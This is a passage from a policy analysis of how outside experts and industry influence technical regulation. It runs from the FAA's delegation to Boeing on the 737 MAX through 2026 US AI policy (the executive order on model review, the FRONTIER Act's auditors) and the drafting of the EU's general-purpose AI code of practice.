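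An engineer's finding that a part meets the rules counts as the FAA's own, so the engineer does more than advise. In the formal theory of delegation, this arrangement makes sense when the expert's bias is small and the agency can limit the expert's choices. The FAA set that limit by listing the findings it would make itself, and drawing up a good list required knowing which parts of the plane were dangerous.

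In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, an updated version of a plane first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild system for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive.

The FAA asked a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine what had happened. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system. The FAA had delegated a high share of the compliance findings to Boeing, had too few specialists on the project, and in some cases relied on engineers with little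 experience of the technology. The agency's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS left it unable to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were good enough.

A description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need did not fully understand the system either. The regulator's ignorance was therefore partly due to what Boeing told it, as Roll Call reported in *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

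The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and a regulator has little chance of checking a result it doesn't know about.

Two 737 MAX planes crashed after take-off, one from Jakarta in October 2018 and one from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered the flight-control software MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to add emergency instructions to their manuals but let the planes keep flying. It grounded them three days after the second. The FAA (2022) later identified the single sensor, the repeated commands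 and the system's power over the tail as safety problems to fix.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the review panel thought that extensive delegation was compatible with safety if the regulator stayed engaged. It objected that the FAA had handed over the findings without keeping enough people to supervise them. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and wanted them to be able to speak to the agency's engineers without fear of punishment.

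That last point makes it harder to treat a company as one biased expert. The engineers with delegated authority were professionals who might disagree with their managers. Their bias depended partly on how Boeing treated them, which the FAA could influence. A 2020 law tried to reduce that bias by requiring the agency to approve each engineer's appointment and by penalizing managers who interfere with their work. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical systems until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

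The EU's aviation agency, EASA, completed its own extended design review of the repaired plane before letting it fly in Europe again, and summarized the review in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Separately, the FAA took back from Boeing the final sign-off on each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume this work in alternate weeks.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Adviser's stake | Opposed expertise | In-house ability to verify | Publicity | Power to decide |
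|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Members worked in the field; public members joined in 1978 | Outside critics, one of whom sued | Strong | Open meetings and recorded votes | NIH director |
| Nuclear reactors | Industry backgrounds, but no financial stake in the licence | Committee questions both the company and NRC staff | Strong | Published letters, some closed sessions | NRC |
| Dual_EC | NSA could gain from a weakness | Outside cryptographers, whose warnings NIST set aside | None on elliptic curves | Published standard, but some NSA comments were private | NIST, which deferred to the NSA |
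| 737 MAX | Boeing employed the engineers | Almost none before the crashes | Weak on MCAS | Very little before the crashes | Boeing's engineers on many findings |

Regulation failed only in the two cases where the regulator could not check what it was told. An adviser's stake in the outcome seems to be a less reliable predictor of failure. The biologists had an obvious interest in looser rules, yet loosening them turned out well because the NIH could follow the evidence.

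Outside critics did not make up for NIST's lack of expertise. Cryptographers identified the trapdoor in Dual_EC years before the leak, but NIST had nobody who could weigh their argument against the NSA's assurances. In-house experts help an agency check its adviser and recognize when the adviser's critics are right.

Public knowledge of the weakness in Dual_EC did not change the decision to standardize it. It did limit the damage, because many engineers avoided the algorithm. Pilots could not guard against MCAS in the same way because their manuals did not describe it.

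The 737 MAX also shows a risk in the plan to limit the reactor committee to novel issues. MCAS was a modified function in a new version of a fifty-year-old plane, and its danger came from a change that the paperwork did not fully reflect. A reviewer who looked only at what the applicant or the agency had labelled novel could easily have missed that change. A first-of-a-kind reactor probably deserves more of the committee's limited attention than the twentieth copy. But reviews would be safer if the committee could also choose some routine-looking changes to examine without asking the NRC first.

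We selected these four cases, so they can suggest causes but not prove them. Two were chosen because they are well-known failures, and delegated findings that prove correct rarely get reports. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the certification system that approved MCAS had also helped limit US airline passenger deaths to one in more than ten years. In both failures, the adviser had a strong stake, the regulator lacked expertise and some important information was private, so we cannot tell which of the three mattered most. The FAA could use its records for a better test. Across many aircraft certifications, it could compare how often the findings it delegated and the findings it kept later needed a safety order to correct them, allowing for how difficult the systems were.

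## How outside experts enter AI rules in the United States

No federal agency has issued a binding safety rule for frontier models, so American AI law has no counterpart to an aircraft certificate or a reactor licence. Outside experts contribute to federal AI policy mostly through private talks with officials, presidential councils and draft bills, few of which create a docket.

### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

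On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

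Outsiders can see part of how this executive order changed before Trump signed it, which is unusual for the pre-proposal stage. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. The shelved draft was nearly identical to the signed order but gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a lobbying firm.

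The window shrank by two-thirds, to thirty days. The companies had wanted a shorter window, and some had asked for a larger cut, but it is unclear how much they influenced the decision. Thirty days may be enough if the government's tests take a week or two. Outside experts cannot judge whether it is because the tests are classified, and they had no chance to comment because an executive order needs no comment period.

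On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, in practice, this amounts to licensing. The arrangement gives outsiders very little say, because export control law exempts the department from notice and comment and from most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. As a result, no docket records whose technical advice the department took.

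The withdrawal also changes what "voluntary" means. Like a party to a negotiated rulemaking, a developer deciding whether to offer 30 days of access now has to consider how the department might respond to a refusal. That pressure probably makes the framework more effective than its wording suggests. It also makes the real terms harder for outsiders to see, because they depend on conversations between a few officials and a few companies.

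### The testing centre

Any of these arrangements needs government staff who can test a model themselves. These staff work in a small Commerce Department unit that the Biden administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which matches an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch.

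The US centre for AI safety receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and since then the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

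Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. The administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

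Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and the centre needs the money. But the end of publication is a loss either way, because outsiders cannot find mistakes in a model test when its method and result are secret.

### Advisers to the President

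In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies about a week earlier, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force's four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the force will handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

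All four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are federal officials, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act probably does not apply to it. If so, the force can hear from companies much more often than from consumer groups without publishing a notice or a list of meetings. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority, so any binding rule would still have to come from an agency that does.

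The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology consists largely of outsiders. Trump re-established it by executive order and appointed the first members on 25 March 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026). They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture investor Marc Andreessen. The best-known academic, the physicist John Martinis, had also co-founded a company. The council's job is to recommend ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

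Trump has now asked this council for a report on the risks of AI. Its members know a great deal about chips, data centres and the AI business, and their allegiances are clear. But most of them would lose money if the government slowed the building of larger models. A dozen advisers who share a bias may tell Trump little more than one would. A report that finds a serious risk would be more informative than one that finds none, because that finding would go against most members' interests.

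An earlier board, the Department of Homeland Security's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, had a wider membership. The department appointed it in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, as well as civil-rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The department dissolved the board in January 2025 when it ended the terms of everyone on its advisory committees.

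### Rulemaking under the FRONTIER Act

Congress could give outside experts a formal role by passing the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its sponsors drew the bill from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. It is the most detailed federal plan for outside checks on AI, and the next Congress could reuse its text.

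The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on the richest developers.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
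| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules, covering the minimum content of safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and the kinds of model changes that trigger new duties. All three would have to go through notice and comment.

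Half a year is only about a sixth of the average time the EPA takes for its more substantial rules. A new office writing three proposals at once would have little choice but to take drafts and data from whoever had them ready, mostly the developers. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to record contacts before a proposal comes out. It also authorizes no money for the office beyond fees that cover a register of developers.

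The third set of rules would decide which changes require a new report, a question like the one about security patches in the imaginary testing rule. Developers must report on a model again after a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how they deploy it that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Each large developer would describe in its own framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. The Under Secretary's criteria would limit that discretion, so a few words in this rule could determine how many new versions are released without a new report.

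Public comments could lead the Under Secretary to raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not to lower them, because the bill allows only increases. The bill also asks the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Those advances would be a reason to lower the computing threshold, but a safety group that made this argument could at best stop an increase.

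### Who would choose and pay the auditors

As one of two outside checks, the bill would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. The developer can forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

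The very large developers would also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than whether a company kept its promises. Yet the bill bans financial interests and pay tied to results only in the section on the yearly audit. For IVOs, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, which must require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders for independence. Comments on those rules could therefore matter more than comments on any others.

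In both cases the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Financial auditing had a similar problem before Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress moved the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to independent members of its board, required lead audit partners to rotate, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the hiring and rotation rules.

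An IVO with fewer clients has a stronger financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an IVO has three clients that pay equal fees. It would certainly lose a client by giving it a harsh report, and it might lose its licence by giving a dangerous model a lenient one. A harsh report would then lose it a third of its income, while a lenient one would put all of its income at risk, so leniency is more profitable on average whenever the chance of losing the licence is below one in three. With ten clients, the threshold is one in ten. With one client, leniency is more profitable unless the IVO is certain to lose its licence. Real developers would not drop an auditor after every bad report, so all three thresholds would be lower, but they would stay in the same order.

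This resembles Pham-Kanter's finding that only FDA advisers tied solely to a drug's sponsor clearly leaned its way. It is a concern here because so few companies would need an IVO. Ripon Advance reports that Representative Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said it focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier. An IVO could depend less on those companies by also doing the yearly audits for smaller developers.

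The bill has some good protections against an auditor becoming captive to the developer. The IVO must submit an assessment at least every six months, and each one must go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften it first. Each assessment must describe any limits the developer put on the IVO's access. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model.

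An independent verification organization (IVO) would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This rule punishes leniency, but it may also tempt IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make it harder for officials to find the one that matters.

IVOs would face little risk of being sued. Victims of a catastrophe could sue only for death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of it. The argument for immunity is that no auditor could insure itself against a disaster that kills thousands, so without protection there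 might be no IVOs. The drawback is that licensing becomes nearly the only way to hold IVOs to account, and the fines in that part of the bill apply to developers.

Licensing depends on a government office that can judge applicants' plans. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. The Under Secretary would set up expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill creates no other advisory bodies, and it does not specify who may sit on the panels, how to balance their membership, or whether the Under Secretary must respond to their advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably apply, and because a licence concerns one applicant, panellists appointed as special government employees would come under the stricter conflict-of-interest rules. The panels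 would have no role in writing the three sets of rules.

The bill repeatedly requires independence from the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every year. It contains no similar protection against the administration. An Under Secretary who disliked an IVO's findings could look for grounds to revoke its licence, or license only friendlier applicants. That risk is plausible, given the dismissal of the whole vaccine committee in 2025.

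Developers would redact the reports before the public saw them, and the government's copies would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information law. Federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction, but researchers could not.

The bill's requirements would take effect slowly. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the IVO rules would be due at the end of June 2027. If the Under Secretary then took three months to license the first IVO, the largest developers would have until about September 2028 to hire one, and its first report might not arrive until early 2029. If no IVO were ever licensed, developers would never have to hire one.

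The bill's limits on state law would take effect immediately because it sets no later date for them. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. California's requirement to publish a framework could therefore lapse up to a year before the federal requirement began.

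### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Developers are also drafting rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

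| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked bill | Amodei's November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Evaluators need no licence | Outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies |
| Stopping a model | Commerce Secretary orders it; courts review final orders | Government must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block risky training |
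| Criticism | Verification not truly independent | Weaker than the main bill | "Regulatory capture" |

Unlicensed evaluators could start work sooner, and a hostile administration could not shut them down by revoking a licence. But a developer could hire the least demanding firm it could find, and no official would judge the firm's methods. Evaluators inside the companies would be better placed to find results a developer had not reported, which was the problem with Boeing's simulator test. But they would work every day beside the people they were checking, so it would matter a great deal who employed them.

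David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and established companies can gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. But the waiting period would apply first to the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would give the developers behind them time to catch up. Sacks has not offered the evidence that Carpenter and Moss's standard requires, and no agency has yet adopted the plan.

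To study regulatory capture in AI policy, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a paper published in 2024. Fifteen described agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, 13 described advocacy, and 10 described influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that industry would prevent regulation, weaken it, or tilt it towards some goals over others. The counts reflect which channels a small group of experts found plausible at the time, and do not measure how often companies used them or whether they worked.

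A 2026 study looked for examples of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The catalogue is useful, but it doesn't measure how common capture is. Journalists report on lobbying when it looks scandalous and rarely when officials turn a company down. Several articles may describe the same event, and a company that privately persuades an agency to drop a rule may never appear in the news. Coders also have to decide what counts as capture, and they can seldom tell from a news story what the officials would have done otherwise.

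### California and Colorado

State legislatures publish successive versions of their bills, so it is easier to see what advisers changed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. It published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final report in June. Newsom signed SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, that September.

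| Working group's advice | In SB 53 before the draft report? | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, for certain employees |
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | No | Yes |
| Set up reporting of serious incidents | No | Yes, to the state's emergency office |
| Encourage outside assessment of risks | No | Only disclosure of whether and how developers used outside evaluators |

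The group was not responsible for the whistleblower rules, which were already in the bill. It much more plausibly influenced the rules on disclosure and incident reports, which Senator Scott Wiener added after the group's report. The law's preamble also refers to the group. But Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, had contained versions of both rules. The group may have persuaded Newsom more than the legislature, by endorsing parts of a policy he had just rejected as a whole.

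The legislature only partly followed the group's advice on outside assessment. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the final vote. They may have done this because companies objected, because there were few qualified auditors, or to avoid a second veto. The FRONTIER Act would restore the audit requirement nationally while overriding much of SB 53. It also adopts SB 53's computing threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk, so the California law has already influenced Congress.

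Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran World Labs, an AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that also fought the bill. The group still recommended more disclosure than California then required. That recommendation is more credible because Li's views and business ties would suggest advice against regulation. The group's caution about heavier duties fits those ties, so it warrants more skepticism.

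In Colorado, advisers seem to have had more influence on the text of the law. The state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while asking for changes. A task force reported in February 2025 but could not agree on the most disputed changes. That August, the legislature postponed the law to June 2026. Polis then convened a working group, which in March 2026 proposed replacing the duty to prevent discrimination with narrower duties, mainly to tell people when an automated system had influenced an important decision about them. The legislature passed a similar revision in May 2026.

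The revision closely matches the working group's draft, which is good evidence that the group shaped the wording. It is weaker evidence that the group changed the policy, because Polis had wanted a lighter law since 2024 and chose who would draft it.

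## How outside experts enter AI rules in the European Union and international bodies

Outside experts wrote the European Union's detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, check compliance. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would instead have officials write the rules and outside experts help check that companies follow them.

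### The legal effect of the code

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market, called providers, must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test and secure the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

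The Act leaves open how much testing or documentation is enough, and the code fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does.

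The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) explained that, once the code was drafted, the AI Office and the AI Board would judge whether it was adequate. The AI Office is a unit of the Commission, and the AI Board represents the member states. The Commission could then give an adequate code general validity across the EU, or write common rules itself if the code was inadequate.

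That fallback should have strengthened the drafters, because companies that wrecked the code risked getting something worse. But the Commission badly wanted signatures. In Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, one contributor argued that signatures were the Commission's best way to show that the Act did not hold back innovation, and recounted that the Commission first suggested a grace period for signatories in private meetings with providers. So although the big developers could not veto the text, they could make the code look like a failure by refusing to sign.

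### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office picked the drafters from academics and other independent experts who volunteered. Candidates needed technical knowledge, the ability to run a large consultation, and no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. They had to declare their interests, though the Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations. The work was unpaid and intensive, and ran from September 2024 to April 2025. Thirteen people became chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and companies' internal governance.

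Nearly 1,000 people joined the plenary, which was open to applications from eligible companies, campaign groups, rightsholders' organizations and academics. The chairs wrote the text and the participants commented on it. Nobody voted on it, and unlike an American negotiating committee, the chairs did not need everyone's consent.

According to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs published a first draft in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. After each draft, the working groups met online and participants sent written comments. The final code appeared on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

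Providers also met the chairs in separate workshops during each round, the first on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the arrangement by saying that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. This is reasonable, since nobody else knew how the largest models were trained and tested. But the first workshop let the companies give their views at the pre-proposal stage, when, as the EPA's air-toxics rules suggest, a draft is easiest to shape.

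### Three commitments, draft by draft

The fullest account of what changed between drafts comes from critics. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organization LobbyControl, compares the second and third drafts with confidential lobbying papers. The table also includes the final text.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
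| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that every covered provider must assess |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information | No separate commitment |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and a ban in the terms of use |

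Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become optional. This is better evidence of influence than most dockets offer, because the request was specific and the change matched it, but it doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. The chairs may have been persuaded by the companies' legal argument that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, while a small, simple hiring program can also discriminate.

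Critics replied that the third draft required providers to look for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and that providers would decide what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission with their concerns. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' intent and action are well documented. It is still disputed whether the change harmed the public and whether the lobbying caused it.

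On copyright, companies got the commitment on third-party datasets removed, after arguing that it would reverse the burden of proof. But the final text is firmer than the third draft on infringing output. It also has web crawlers exclude sites known for publishing copyrighted works without permission, using a list that the EU will maintain, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

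One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had also resisted outside evaluation of models, though less fiercely than it resisted the copyright measures. The final code still requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. If few evaluators exist, the second exception could cover many cases.

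### Who got to talk to the drafters

Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the providers on the reported list of workshop invitations. About 350 other organizations had to rely on the plenary and working groups. Their members submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants upvoted them, and officials normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants, did not get one, and copied names from the screen to find possible allies.

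Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although they suspected their presence would be used to legitimize it.

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. His claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, in which the AI Office promised providers workshops in addition to the plenary. A better defence would be that the Commission had announced the extra access openly and had a reason for it.

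The European Commission also promised in *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to give all participants minutes of the workshops. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes never came. This seems a more serious failing than the workshops themselves, because with the minutes a safety group could have challenged a company's claim about what testing was feasible before the chairs relied on it. Krishna and Morgan found that this kind of rebuttal makes opposed experts most informative.

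Much of this evidence comes from a campaign group and anonymous insiders. Industry had complaints too, and Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true by headcount. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society participants praised the process as inclusive but struggled with its speed and the technical knowledge it required. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

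The campaigners also complained about the consultants who supported the drafting. The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it worked on the code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). An expert on public administration said that the Commission has wide discretion and that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

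The consultants did not write the code, but insiders said they prepared meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments before the chairs saw them. That is a fairly powerful position when thirteen unpaid people have to digest comments from a thousand participants. A consultant can make one side's points come out clearer without deliberately distorting anything.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta, whose chief lobbyist had threatened not to sign without significant changes, is not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

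The companies that signed now belong to a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. Many practical questions, such as what counts as a qualified outside evaluator, will come up there, and the code's critics have no equivalent place in those discussions.

The code may also require less than the Act in some cases. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly excuses them from this in certain circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. If the complaint is right, a voluntary code has in effect narrowed a duty that the legislature imposed.

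### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The chairs' work ended with the code. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to provide continuing advice. The Commission selects them for their current scientific or technical expertise, and its rules allow up to 60 members on renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests.

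This is stricter than the FDA's rules, and it avoids having to decide whether ties to several companies are harmless. In AI, however, it could exclude much of the relevant expertise, because developers employ or fund many of the people who understand the newest models.

The panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models carry systemic risk. It can also send a formal alert, with facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified that way. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to help. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its own work.

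Unlike the FDA's committees, the panel can therefore start a case on its own. But the Act does not require the Commission to act on an alert or to publish it. If the Commission did nothing, the public might never learn of the alert. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including through fines, only since August 2026, so the panel has had little time to build a record.

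The advisory forum is a separate body whose members are expected to have a stake in the rules. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial members, and among the commercial ones, large companies and smaller firms, including start-ups. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organizations have permanent seats. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board but cannot send alerts. It meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report.

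Scientific panel members resemble the American system's special government employees, and forum members resemble its representatives. Because the two groups sit in separate bodies, forum members cannot pass for neutral experts, which makes the mislabelling that the Government Accountability Office found in 2004 much harder.

### Standards and the timetable

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical devices. The technical detail for these systems is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators must treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The code gives its signatories weaker protection.

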